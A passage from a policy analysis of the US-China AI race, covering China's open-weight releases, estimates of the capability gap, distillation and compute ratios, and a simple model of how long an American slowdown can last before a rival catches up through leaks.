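The policy also suits China's commercial position. Lohn described Chinese companies as competing for reach by giving away models that are good enough for many purposes, which undercuts American companies' sales and reduces the leverage the United States would have as the world's supplier. Moonshot's open release can spread K3 far beyond the computers Moonshot can afford. Many Chinese researchers also believe in openness for its own sake, and some told Lily Ottinger, another ChinaTalk writer, that it was in their blood.

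There are also signs that China's open-source policy could change. Zakaria suspected that Xi had praised open source because some Chinese developers wanted to close their models. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast, recalled that Xi gave a similar speech at Davos in 2017, presenting China as open for business. Within weeks China was putting economic pressure on South Korea. Xi also said in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and called for monitoring and early warning of its risks.

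ChinaTalk's writers sketched three possible futures for a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos.

- **Let It Rip.** The developer publishes the weights just as Moonshot and Zhipu have done. Zakaria saw no sign of a system in the government for catching a dangerous model beforehand.
- **China's Glasswing.** Government and industry test the model and prepare for its effects before anyone releases it. The name comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could repair their software.
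- **Black Box.** The state takes the best model for its own use, partly nationalises the developer, and allows only a weakened version onto the market.

Schneider, Ottinger and Zakaria each gave the Black Box scenario a 15% chance. Zakaria objected that officials would have to recognise an exceptional model in advance, and the rules do not seem to require tests for hacking or biological skills. Zhang, who wrote the scenario, thought the authorities were in closer contact with developers than the rules suggest. Ottinger expected a Mythos-level model to change Beijing's attitude, though Chinese researchers had told her they made their models exactly as safe as the law demands and thought no further about it.

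On this evidence, China will probably keep publishing strong models as long as it is behind and no disaster follows. But most of the commercial reasons for openness apply to a country that is catching up, which can win customers while giving away little that its competitor lacks. If China moved ahead, publishing its best models would mean giving away its lead, and possibly a weapon. A leader that slows down can therefore count on Chinese openness while it is still ahead, when it needs that openness least, but can rely on it much less once China has overtaken it.

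### Open weights reach everyone

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any government, company or criminal group can get them, and nobody can take them back. Ordinary individuals can't afford the chips needed for the largest models, but Zakaria pointed out that a couple of million dollars is little obstacle to an organisation or a rich person with bad intentions. Ottinger worried about a market where criminals sell newly found software flaws, which would likely benefit North Korea, among others.

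The danger may be smaller than it sounds. Schneider suggested that companies renting out computing power could turn hackers away, and that defenders, who have far more money to spend on AI than attackers, might fix the vulnerabilities within a month. Nobody had yet been able to test this with an open model as capable as Mythos.

Criminals and small states that want to use AI for attacks can already use the best open-weight models, however fast the United States moves. An American slowdown can therefore delay only the abilities that no open model has yet, and how long the delay lasts depends on how far Chinese developers can get without American help.

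## How far behind the rival would be if the leader slowed

While American companies keep releasing better models for Chinese developers to learn from, it is hard to observe how far those developers could get alone. The gap between the two countries' best models is much easier to measure, and people arguing about a slowdown often cite it as if it settled the question.

### Three measures of the gap

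The observed gap is the number of months since the leader first had a model as good as the rival's best model today. Calculating it requires only test scores and release dates.

The time the rival will need to match today's best model is a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls this the forward-looking gap and calls the observed gap backward-looking. Forecasters usually extrapolate from the rival's recent progress, which includes whatever the rival has gained by learning from the leader.

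The gap under a slowdown is how far behind the rival would be each month if the leader slowed. It depends on the rival's independent rate, which is how fast the rival would advance with nothing new from the leader.

The leader again starts at step 6 and the rival at step 0, where a step is one month of the leader's full-speed progress. This time the rival also advances one step a month for as long as the leader races, so the observed gap stays at six months. A self-reliant rival makes the whole step on its own, while a dependent rival makes a quarter of it and gets the rest from the leader's new work. Then the leader pauses, and the leaks stop at once.

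| | Self-reliant rival | Dependent rival |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap before the pause | 6 months | 6 months |
| Forecast time to reach the leader's current model, if the leader keeps racing | 6 months | 6 months |
| Distance behind after six months of the pause | None | 4.5 steps |
| Time to draw level during the pause | 6 months | 24 months |

An observer could not tell these rivals apart by any test score from before the pause. In practice, a rival that depends on the leader would catch up somewhat sooner than the table shows, because it could keep learning from the leader's latest models for a while.

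The backward- and forward-looking gaps can also differ. In July 2026 scaling01 put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about five months behind the American frontier, but expected Chinese models to take 8.6 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, counting from its release in April. Mythos Preview was a large jump, and Chinese models were not improving fast enough to match it in five months. Both estimates come from a period when American companies were racing, so neither measures the gap under a slowdown.

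In their December 2026 post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue mainly that the question for pacing is how large the gap between the United States and China would be if Americans slowed down. They are considering the domestic-first version of Plan A, which fails if China can catch up while American companies slow down. Their argument seems right, but the observed gap still matters because it is how far behind China would start.

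### Estimates of the observed gap

The most careful estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from more than 50 tests into one overall ability for each model. Each test has a difficulty, which is the ability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. Analysts use a statistical model to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best predict all the known scores. This lets them compare models that were given different tests, and very easy tests do little to separate strong models.

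To turn scores into months, scaling01 found the American models that scored just above and just below Kimi K3 and counted back to their release dates. Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one from the first test results. The same method produced a much smaller gap with the Artificial Analysis Index, a popular ranking that gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems.

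The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how well AI models can hack. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with the best closed models.

| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
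| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3, or 6.1 from trend lines |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis Index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6, or 2.9 from trend lines |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |

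AISI has since found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, is about as good as Claude Mythos 5, from June, at attacking three new simulated networks. The lag in hacking is therefore about four months, roughly the same as in July.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller than it does in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10 to 15% over the year before. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the American think tank SCSP, gives ECI scores of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a difference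 of 3%. But Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate a five-point gain takes more than four months.

Even the conversion from points to months is rough. In early 2026, open-weight models were four months behind and scored eight points lower on average, but at 14 points a year, eight points is nearly seven months of progress. Scores jump whenever a strong model comes out, so the estimated lag depends on whether one counts back to a release date or divides the point gap by the average rate of progress.

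The gap has also varied widely. Reading from Epoch's chart, SCSP put it at about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and nine by November 2025. Anyone who had projected the trend forward in January 2025 would have expected China to overtake within months.

### Why the tests disagree

Kimi K3 looks strongest on the tests Moonshot chose. By scaling01's count, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Twenty-four of the tests measured vision or work as an agent. None covered hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and they included little serious mathematics. The results support the claim that K3 codes about as well as the leading American models, but not that it equals them overall.

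K3 did worse on tests that Moonshot did not choose. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. British and American government testers examined its hacking ability in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can build a complete attack from a known software flaw. K3's overall score was 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

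One reason for the pattern is that developers can practise for well-known public tests. Coding is also easy to practise, because a program either runs or doesn't. A Chinese developer with limited computing power may sensibly use it for the skills customers pay for and let other skills lag.

Chinese models have improved a great deal at real work, which is a harder test to prepare for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the stir it caused in January 2025. By August 2026 they judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working backwards from fixes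 that had not yet reached users.

Release dates can also make the gap look smaller than it is. In the forum exchange *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap at under two months, because Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Another replied that the gap was nearer six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. American companies also spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 thought could hide another month of the gap.

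For a decision about pace, the broader measures deserve more weight than the coding rankings. By those broader measures, the gap was probably four to seven months in mid-2026. Coding still matters because it is part of AI research. K3 and Fable 5 tied for first on a test of writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and faster programs allow more experiments on the same chips. China may therefore be closest in some of the skills that would help it advance on its own.

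### Homegrown and US-derived ability

According to tilmanr and Schaeffer, Chinese models' abilities come from two groups of inputs. The domestic inputs are China's own computing power, talent and data. The US-derived inputs are smuggled computing power, distillation, purchased practice environments (automatically marked tasks used to train models by trial and error), espionage, returning staff, and the help Chinese researchers get from American models.

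A slowdown would not affect all the US-derived inputs equally.

| Input | Part | Likely effect of an American slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computing power | Homegrown | None |
| Talent | Homegrown | None |
| Data | Homegrown | None |
| Smuggled computing power | US-derived | None, since smuggling depends on border controls and not on the pace of research |
| Distillation | US-derived | Fades once Chinese developers have learned what they can from the latest models on sale |
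| Bought practice environments | US-derived | Little, as long as the sellers keep selling |
| Espionage and returning staff | US-derived | Continues, with fewer new methods to pass on |
| Help from American models in research | US-derived | Continues at its present level, without improving |

The independent rate is therefore higher than the homegrown part alone suggests. Distillation would lose the most, and tilmanr and Schaeffer also single it out because it plausibly contributes a lot and is comparatively easy to prevent.

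Nobody has measured how much each input contributes. Just after K3 came out, the independent researcher Gavin Leech shared a rough estimate, which *America First* repeated without knowing how confident he was in it. SCSP warned that test scores alone cannot separate China's own progress from what it gained by distillation. The remaining evidence is indirect and concerns chips, methods and behaviour.

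### The ratio of computing power

Computing power is the easiest homegrown input to count, but the size of the American advantage depends on what one counts. In Federal Reserve figures from October 2025, the United States leads China by about five to one in high-end capacity. In Epoch's import data, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, or seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, uses nine to one.

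Official figures miss some of the chips China can use. In *The Epoch Brief* for October, Stewart (2026) reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries through cloud services.

Ratios between companies vary more. Parrack puts one leading American company's computing power at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

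Research speeds up less than proportionally with more chips, since some experiments depend on the results of others. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in chips makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally good models, so the Chinese company would work at a little over half the American speed. That speedup is close to the square root of 3.5. Applying the same square-root rule to the national ratios of five, seven and nine to one gives China between 33% and 45% of the American speed. This assumes that each country could pool all its chips, which neither does.

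### How developers with fewer chips keep up

Chinese developers haven't fallen steadily further behind, as they would have if only computing power mattered. Epoch's essay considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power might make up the difference.

The rival could invent better methods. DeepSeek produced two that Epoch cites as signs of excellent research judgement. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a model needs while it reads and writes long texts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) reduces the computing power needed for trial-and-error training by comparing several answers to the same problem, instead of training a second model to judge them. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

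Still, Epoch saw no reason to expect poorer developers to invent faster than rich ones. Most of a developer's computing power goes to experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. Some inventions work better at larger scale. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for prices.

A developer could also copy methods, and much of the benefit comes from knowing that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. But a developer that copies a method still has to do a new training run, which might take three months, and American companies can copy Chinese methods just as easily.

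MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. A company that could copy finished recipes would have little reason to experiment that much. This is some of the best evidence that a substantial part of Chinese progress is homegrown.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, helps the follower far more than the leader. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's answers needed several times less pre-training than ordinary models to reach a given score on hard science questions, and at least hundreds of times less on a mathematics test. Such narrow tests exaggerate the benefit. Olmo 3, an American open model, outperformed the best open models of its size across several tests with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of its methods. Epoch tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce the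 computing power needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

If distillation is worth a factor of three, for example, it reduces a ten-to-one disadvantage to just over three to one. Chinese models would keep what they have already learned after a slowdown. But a Chinese developer trying to surpass the best American model on sale would have to do so without distillation's help, and its disadvantage would return to roughly ten to one.

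How much distillation matters in practice is still disputed. Although Nathan Lambert thinks most of it is dull data work, he also thinks the amount of text MiniMax may have taken from Claude could meaningfully improve a model's later training, though not replace the developer's own large-scale practice. Epoch agrees on both points. In September Lambert discussed the size of the gap and distillation's part in it with Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch's insights team. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) was struck by how uncertain both of them were about where AI is heading.

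Analysts consulted for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) thought efficiency, alongside distillation, helped explain the narrowing gap. Yet Chinese organisations clearly still find American models' outputs useful. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of those outputs in training, partly to offset the shortage of chips (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

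scaling01 found that leading Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis Index since about autumn 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation could explain this, but so could training heavily for public tests, luck, or including only the most successful Chinese companies in the comparison. Following is also easier than leading, because the leader's models show which directions are worth pursuing. If the leader paused, China would keep this advantage only until it caught up.

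### The delays of November 2026

In November 2026, Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot reportedly faced delays after the United States tightened its chip rules and American companies cracked down on distillation. This is the closest thing so far to a test of how China does with less access to chips and American models. Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

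Nine months would be about twice the gap that scaling01 measured in July. If the gap grew from four and a half months to nine over a year, Chinese developers would have advanced at five eighths of the American speed. If it grew that much in six months, they would have advanced at a quarter of the American speed. However, nine months is the top of the forecast, and several factors other than distillation could have widened the gap.

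Chips are the most serious complication, because the chip rules and the distillation crackdown came at the same time and it is impossible to tell from the delays how much each contributed. An American slowdown would deprive China of better models to learn from, but not of chips. Ahmed also mentions that Chinese chips and their software are still maturing, and a developer that switches to them may lose months once and then recover.

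The American side was speeding up as well. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November, 11 points above SCSP's figure for Fable 5, which came out in June. That is about 26 points a year, nearly double the earlier trend. When the leader speeds up, the gap widens even if the rival doesn't slow down.

Moonshot did not stop either. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and the weights in November, and AISI estimated from its tests that the model was only about four months behind at hacking. Delays also happen for ordinary reasons. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026.

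In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts America's three leading developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025, and another little-known company could take the lead if Zhipu and Moonshot falter.

The delays could also understate the crackdown's effect, which may not have fully appeared by November because Chinese developers still had the answers they had collected from American models earlier in the year. On balance, the delays are modest evidence that American inputs matter to China's best developers, but they give little indication of how much.

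### The range for the independent rate

With American help, Chinese developers have roughly kept pace, and they gained a little between 2025 and mid-2026. Their independent rate is therefore at most about one step a month. To reach that rate, they would have to lose nothing when the supply of better American models stopped, which is hard to believe given how much effort Chinese companies put into using those models. Someone who shares Lambert's view of distillation might reasonably put the rate at 0.8 or 0.9 steps a month.

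At the low end, the nine-to-one ratio of computing power suggests about a third of a step. The rate could be lower still, because Parrack's calculation assumes both sides have equally good models to help with research, and China's are worse. But a rate near zero does not fit DeepSeek's inventions or Chinese developers' spending on experiments, and China would have the follower's advantage until it caught up.

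The evidence is therefore consistent with a rate of about a third to nine tenths of a step a month. A rate of around half a step fits best. It is close to Parrack's estimate for individual companies and to AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States, which implies 0.4 to 0.5 steps a month if the starting gap is five or six months. These estimates are rough and may share the same assumptions about chips. Across the full range of rates, China could take from just under six months to fifteen months to close a five-month gap with a paused United States.

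## When a slowdown costs the leader its lead

That range of six to fifteen months assumes that leaks stop the day the leader pauses. If they fade gradually instead, the same independent rates give only about five to eight months.

These figures come from a small mathematical model. It is only illustrative, because it reduces capability to a single number and nobody has measured two of its four quantities. But it shows which slowdowns let the rival overtake and which only shrink the lead, and it reveals a mistake a leader could easily make when choosing its pace.

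### The equation

With progress counted in the same steps as before, the model has four quantities.

- *g* is the leader's full speed, which is one step a month.
- *h* is the rival's independent rate, the steps it would take each month with nothing to copy.
- *G* is the gap, the number of steps by which the rival trails.
- *k* is the rate at which leaks close the gap. If *k* is 0.1 and the rival is six steps behind, leaks carry it forward by 0.6 steps a month.

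The rival therefore advances at *h* + *kG*. The second part grows with the gap because a rival that is far behind has more to copy. It falls to zero when the rival draws level, because then nothing is left to copy. While the leader races, the gap widens by the leader's progress and narrows by the rival's:

change in *G* per month = *g* − *h* − *kG*

If the gap is small, little leaks and the leader pulls away. If it is large, a lot leaks and the rival gains ground. In both cases the gap settles where the leaks exactly make up the difference between the two countries' own speeds:

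settled gap = (*g* − *h*) / *k*

If *h* is half a step a month and *k* is one twelfth, the gap settles at six steps. This is a reasonable round figure for the United States and China, since Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses the same equation, with different letters, to study treaties that would pause AI development.

A leader that has been racing for a long time gains nothing by racing a little longer before it pauses, because its lead has stopped growing. If the lead has settled at six steps and a pause would use up nine, the leader has to widen it first. In this equation, the only ways to do that are to speed up further, slow the rival's own work or reduce the leaks.

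### How long a pause can last

When the leader stops, the gap of *G* steps shrinks by *h* + *kG* a month, where *h* is the rival's own progress and *kG* is what it gains from leaks. If the leader was moving one step a month before the pause and the gap was steady at six steps, a rival with an *h* of 0.25 must have gained the other 0.75 steps a month from leaks, so *k* is 0.75 divided by 6, or 0.125.

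To find when the gap closes, add *h*/*k*, which is 2 here, to the gap. The sum starts at 8. It shrinks at a rate of *k* times its own size, which is ordinary exponential decay, like that of a radioactive material. The rival draws level when the gap is zero and the sum has fallen to 2, a quarter of its starting value. That takes ln(4) / 0.125, or about 11 months, where ln is the natural logarithm. For any rival, the time is

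*T* = *G*₀ × ln(*g*/*h*) / (*g* − *h*)

where *T* is the number of months from the pause to parity and *G*₀ is the gap when the pause begins.

| Rival's independent rate *h* | Leak rate *k* that fits a six-step gap | Months to parity if leaks fade | Months to parity if leaks stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 15 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 11 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 0.042 | 7 | 8 |

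The rival with the leakiest source takes the longest to catch up because it loses the most speed during the pause. All four rivals were moving at one step a month before the pause, which kept the gap steady. A rival with an *h* of 0.75 did three quarters of the work itself and continues to do so. A rival with an *h* of 0.25 depended on leaks for most of its progress, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer to the paused leader. After six months, it has slowed to less than half a step a month and is still 1.8 steps behind, while the rival with an *h* of 0.75 is only 0.7 steps behind.

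No rival in the table closes the six-step gap in under six months, because each managed one step a month with the leader's full help and cannot go faster with less. So the observed gap, in months, is the shortest time in which a rival could catch up with a paused leader, whatever *h* is, unless something speeds the rival up. At the other extreme, a rival that only copies, with an *h* of zero, would halve a six-step gap about every four months and never quite close it. This is the simplest version of the idea in *America First* that Chinese progress is indexed to American progress.

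Gan uses the formula to infer *h* from an American lead of four to eight months and the year-long catch-up that AI Futures Project expects. If the lead is six months, leaks must supply about 80% of the rival's progress, which leaves an *h* of 0.2. The leaks' share would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. But if the leaks stopped at once, a six-month lead would imply an *h* of 0.5. We therefore can't tell from the one-year forecast alone how self-reliant China is, because the inferred *h* also depends on what happens to the leaks during the pause.

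Gan also calculates how small changes affect the time to parity. With a six-month lead and a year to catch up, a 10% cut in either the rival's own research or the leak rate adds about 0.6 months. If the rival is more self-reliant, with an *h* of 0.5, the same cut in its research still adds 0.6 months, but the cut in the leak rate adds only about 0.2.

### The slowest pace at which the leader stays ahead

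A leader can also slow down without stopping. If *s* is its new pace, the gap moves towards (*s* − *h*) / *k*. This value is positive if *s* is greater than *h*, so the leader stays ahead, and negative if *s* is less than *h*, so the rival overtakes.

| Leader's pace *s*, with *h* at 0.5 and a six-step gap at the start | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 (racing) | Stays at 6 steps |
| 0.75 | Settles at 3 steps |
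| 0.6 | Settles at 1.2 steps |
| 0.5 | Shrinks to 2.2 steps after a year and 0.8 after two years, but never reaches zero |
| 0.25 | Reaches zero after 13 months |
| 0 (pausing) | Reaches zero after 8 months |

The slowest constant pace at which the rival never overtakes is therefore exactly *h*. Near parity, the rival has nothing left to copy, so it can pass the leader only if it is faster through its own efforts. If the leader goes slower than *h*, the rival draws level after *G*₀ × ln((*g* − *s*) / (*h* − *s*)) / (*g* − *h*) months.

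This gives matching an exact meaning. A leader that only wants to stay in front matches its rival by advancing at *h*. On the evidence for *h*, that is somewhere between a third and nine tenths of full speed, with half the best guess. A leader that wants to keep a lead of at least *L* steps has to advance at

matching pace = *h* + *kL*

With *h* at 0.5, the leader needs to move at three quarters of full speed to keep three of its six steps of lead. To keep one step, it could stop completely for about six and a half months, until its lead had fallen to one step, and would then need to move at 0.58 steps a month.

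When nothing leaks, a leader can slow to the pace of a half-speed rival and keep its whole lead. But when the rival gets half its speed from the leader's leaks, the gap they settle into depends on the leader's pace. The leader then needs full speed to keep all six steps of its lead, and slowing down shrinks that lead unless the leaks shrink too.

After a slowdown, the lead shrinks less when measured in months than in steps. At three quarters of full speed, the leader takes four months to cover three steps. If the capability gap halved from six steps to three, observers comparing release dates would see the lag fall only from six months to four.

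Small slowdowns reduce the lead very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety laws might add 1 to 2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. If such laws slowed the leader by the full 2% and *h* were 0.5, the lead would settle at 5.76 steps, a loss of about a week of progress. The loss would stop there because the follower gains less from leaks when the lead is smaller. Without leaks, the slowed leader would fall further each month behind where it would have been had it raced.

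Gan converts the threshold into a share of computing power. In this version, AI speeds up research as it improves, and the rival's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed when both have equally good models. Research speed again grows with the square root of computing power. A leader that normally spends half its computing power on making models more capable could therefore stay ahead while spending only 0.86% of its computing power on that work. That figure depends on the rival's low independent research speed, which Gan derived from the forecast of a year. If the rival could manage half the leader's speed by itself, the leader would need to spend 12.5%.

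### Why the rival's observed speed misleads

A leader that wants to match its rival's pace can't find the right speed by measuring how fast the rival is improving before a slowdown. The rival's speed is *h* + *kG*, which equals the leader's speed, *g*, when the gap has settled at (*g* − *h*) / *k*. Because the leader is pulling the rival along, the rival advances at *g* whether it could manage three quarters of a step alone or only a tenth.

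When American models and algorithms leak to China, Chinese test scores reflect the speed of American companies. Those scores have kept pace over the past two years, which might lead an American official to conclude that matching China means going at full speed. But the official would be matching a pace that American companies had set.

The problem remains if the leader slows down. Suppose the leader settles at 0.6 steps a month and the rival's independent rate, *h*, is 0.25. The rival will eventually settle at 0.6 too, so 0.6 will look like exactly the pace the leader needs to stay ahead. The same is true of any pace above *h*.

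The first months after a slowdown are even more misleading. Suppose the same leader cuts its pace to half a step a month, which is twice what it needs to stay ahead. The rival still has a wide gap to close by copying, so it covers about 2.75 steps in the first three months, or 0.92 a month. A leader that then matched the rival's recent speed would go back to 92% of full speed, convinced that it could not pull away from China.

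How the rival's speed changes after the leader slows is useful evidence of how much the rival depends on the leader. A self-reliant rival barely slows down, while a dependent one loses speed month by month, but the difference takes time to appear. Three months into a complete pause, a rival with an *h* of 0.25 is 3.5 steps behind, and one with an *h* of 0.75 is 3.2 steps behind. Current estimates of the gap differ by whole months, so nobody could tell these two rivals apart. After six months the figures are 1.8 and 0.7, which are easier to distinguish, but by then most of the lead is gone. The leader therefore has to estimate *h* from chips, experiments and methods before it slows down, and use the scores afterwards as a check.

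### When almost everything leaks

Poor security means a high *k*. On average, a piece of the leader's advantage lasts for a time of 1/*k* before leaks wipe it out. The table shortens this time and keeps *h* at 0.5.

| How long an advantage lasts on average | Lead while racing | Time until the rival draws level with a paused leader |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 steps | 8 months |
| 3 months | 1.5 steps | 2 months |
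| 1 month | 0.5 steps | 3 weeks |
| 1 week | 0.1 steps | 5 days |

In the last row, the leader's security is so bad that the rival has each advance within days, so the gap is close to zero at any speed. Racing adds practically nothing to the lead and only brings both countries to more powerful AI sooner. If the leader pauses, the rival draws level within a week and then moves ahead through its own work. If the leader matches the rival by advancing at *h*, it stays level or slightly ahead, and loses at most a tenth of a step compared with racing.

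The United States does not appear to be in that position. Its observed lead of several months is evidence that *k* is moderate, although release dates would not reveal a stolen model running inside a Chinese government laboratory. With a six-step gap and an *h* of 0.5, the United States would be in the first row, where matching at *h* would eventually eliminate all six steps of its lead. Weak security reduces how much lead the United States would give up by slowing down, but at the present rate of leakage it would still give up some.

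What leaks also matters. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) studied what happens as training becomes cheaper. Training an image classifier to a given accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. These efficiency improvements have an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given level, and a "performance effect", which raises the level each developer can reach with the same money. Even if everyone receives an improvement at the same time, the developers that spend the most on computing power also gain from it and keep their advantage.

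A complete and instant leak of methods would therefore still leave a gap that depends on chips, even though the equation would give a gap of zero. The gap would close only if finished models leaked as fast as the leader made them, and the rival would still need enough chips to run them. Pilz and colleagues make an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where the leader soon has little left to gain and followers catch up despite having less computing power.

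### Stolen weights and faster research

The equation treats leaks as a steady flow, but the theft of a leading model's weights happens all at once. If the rival can't improve the stolen model, a leader that keeps racing regains a six-step lead after six months.

If the leader pauses on the day of the theft and the rival's engineers can improve the stolen model with further training, the rival moves ahead immediately, at *h* steps a month. If they can't, the rival stays level with the leader until its own models catch up, which takes about eight months when *h* is 0.5.

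After the theft, a leader does better by matching its rival's pace than by pausing. A leader that advances at *h* stays level with a rival that builds on the stolen model at the same rate. It has to go faster to regain a lead. At full speed, with *k* still at one twelfth, it would be 3.8 steps ahead after a year.

A stolen model that can do AI research causes a more lasting problem, because it raises *h*, the rival's independent rate. If *h* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the slowest pace at which the leader stays ahead also rises to 0.75. A leader that stayed at 0.5 would lose a quarter of a step to the rival every month, and all its earlier measurements of the rival would be out of date. The proposed nine-month wait before American companies may use a new model in AI research would make this worse, because a thief would not have to wait.

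*h* can also rise without theft, because Chinese developers pay for American models that help with their research. Suppose another period of racing puts better research assistants on the market, and Chinese developers keep the resulting gains after their access ends, so that *h* rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If *k* stays at one twelfth, the racing leader's own gap shrinks from six steps to 4.8, and it could pause for about six months instead of eight. Racing before pausing would then leave the leader with a smaller reserve than pausing immediately.

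### When the leader can copy back

So far, models and algorithms have flowed only from the leader to the rival. But Chinese developers publish most of their best work, so once the rival is in front, the former leader can use that work to catch up, just as the rival used the leader's.

Let *m* be the rate at which the leader closes its deficit by copying. The rival advances at *h*, since it has nothing left to copy, and the leader advances at *s* plus *m* times the deficit. The deficit therefore stops growing at

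settled deficit = (*h* − *s*) / *m*

Suppose the leader has paused, so *s* is zero, and *h* is 0.5. The deficit settles at six steps if copying back is as slow as the leaks in the main example, with *m* at one twelfth, and at one step if *m* is one half. If the rival publishes its weights, the leader can run the model within days, so the deficit could be very small. If the rival publishes only its methods, the leader needs a new training run, which Epoch AI suggests might take three months. At half a step a month, the rival is 1.5 steps further on by the time the run finishes.

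The formula does not show that the leader effectively stops pausing once the deficit settles, because it then advances at *h*, like its rival. The rival now sets the pace and reaches each new level of capability first. If the leader keeps its pause by refusing to adopt the rival's models, the deficit grows by half a step a month without limit.

A leader with more chips may also be able to retake the lead after a pause. Gan simulates a leader that pauses for 36 months while its rival continues. The rival overtakes it well before the pause ends, but the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after restarting. It recovers because its computing power kept growing during the pause and its own research is over seven times as fast as the rival's. The leader does this without copying from the rival, but the result again depends on a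 low independent rate. Epoch AI expects the advantage of having more chips to grow within a few years, as companies use their best AIs to speed up their own research and those with more chips can run more AIs.

### The conditions for a costless slowdown

Whether a slowdown is costless depends on what the leader is trying to keep.

| What the leader wants to keep | How far it can slow down | For how long |
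|---|---|---|
| First place, during a pause | To a complete stop | At least as many months as the observed gap, and up to *T* |
| First place, permanently | To *h* | For as long as *h* stays the same |
| A lead of at least *L* steps | To *h* + *kL* | For as long as *h* and *k* stay the same |
| Its entire lead | Only as far as it also reduces leaks | For as long as the leaks stay reduced |

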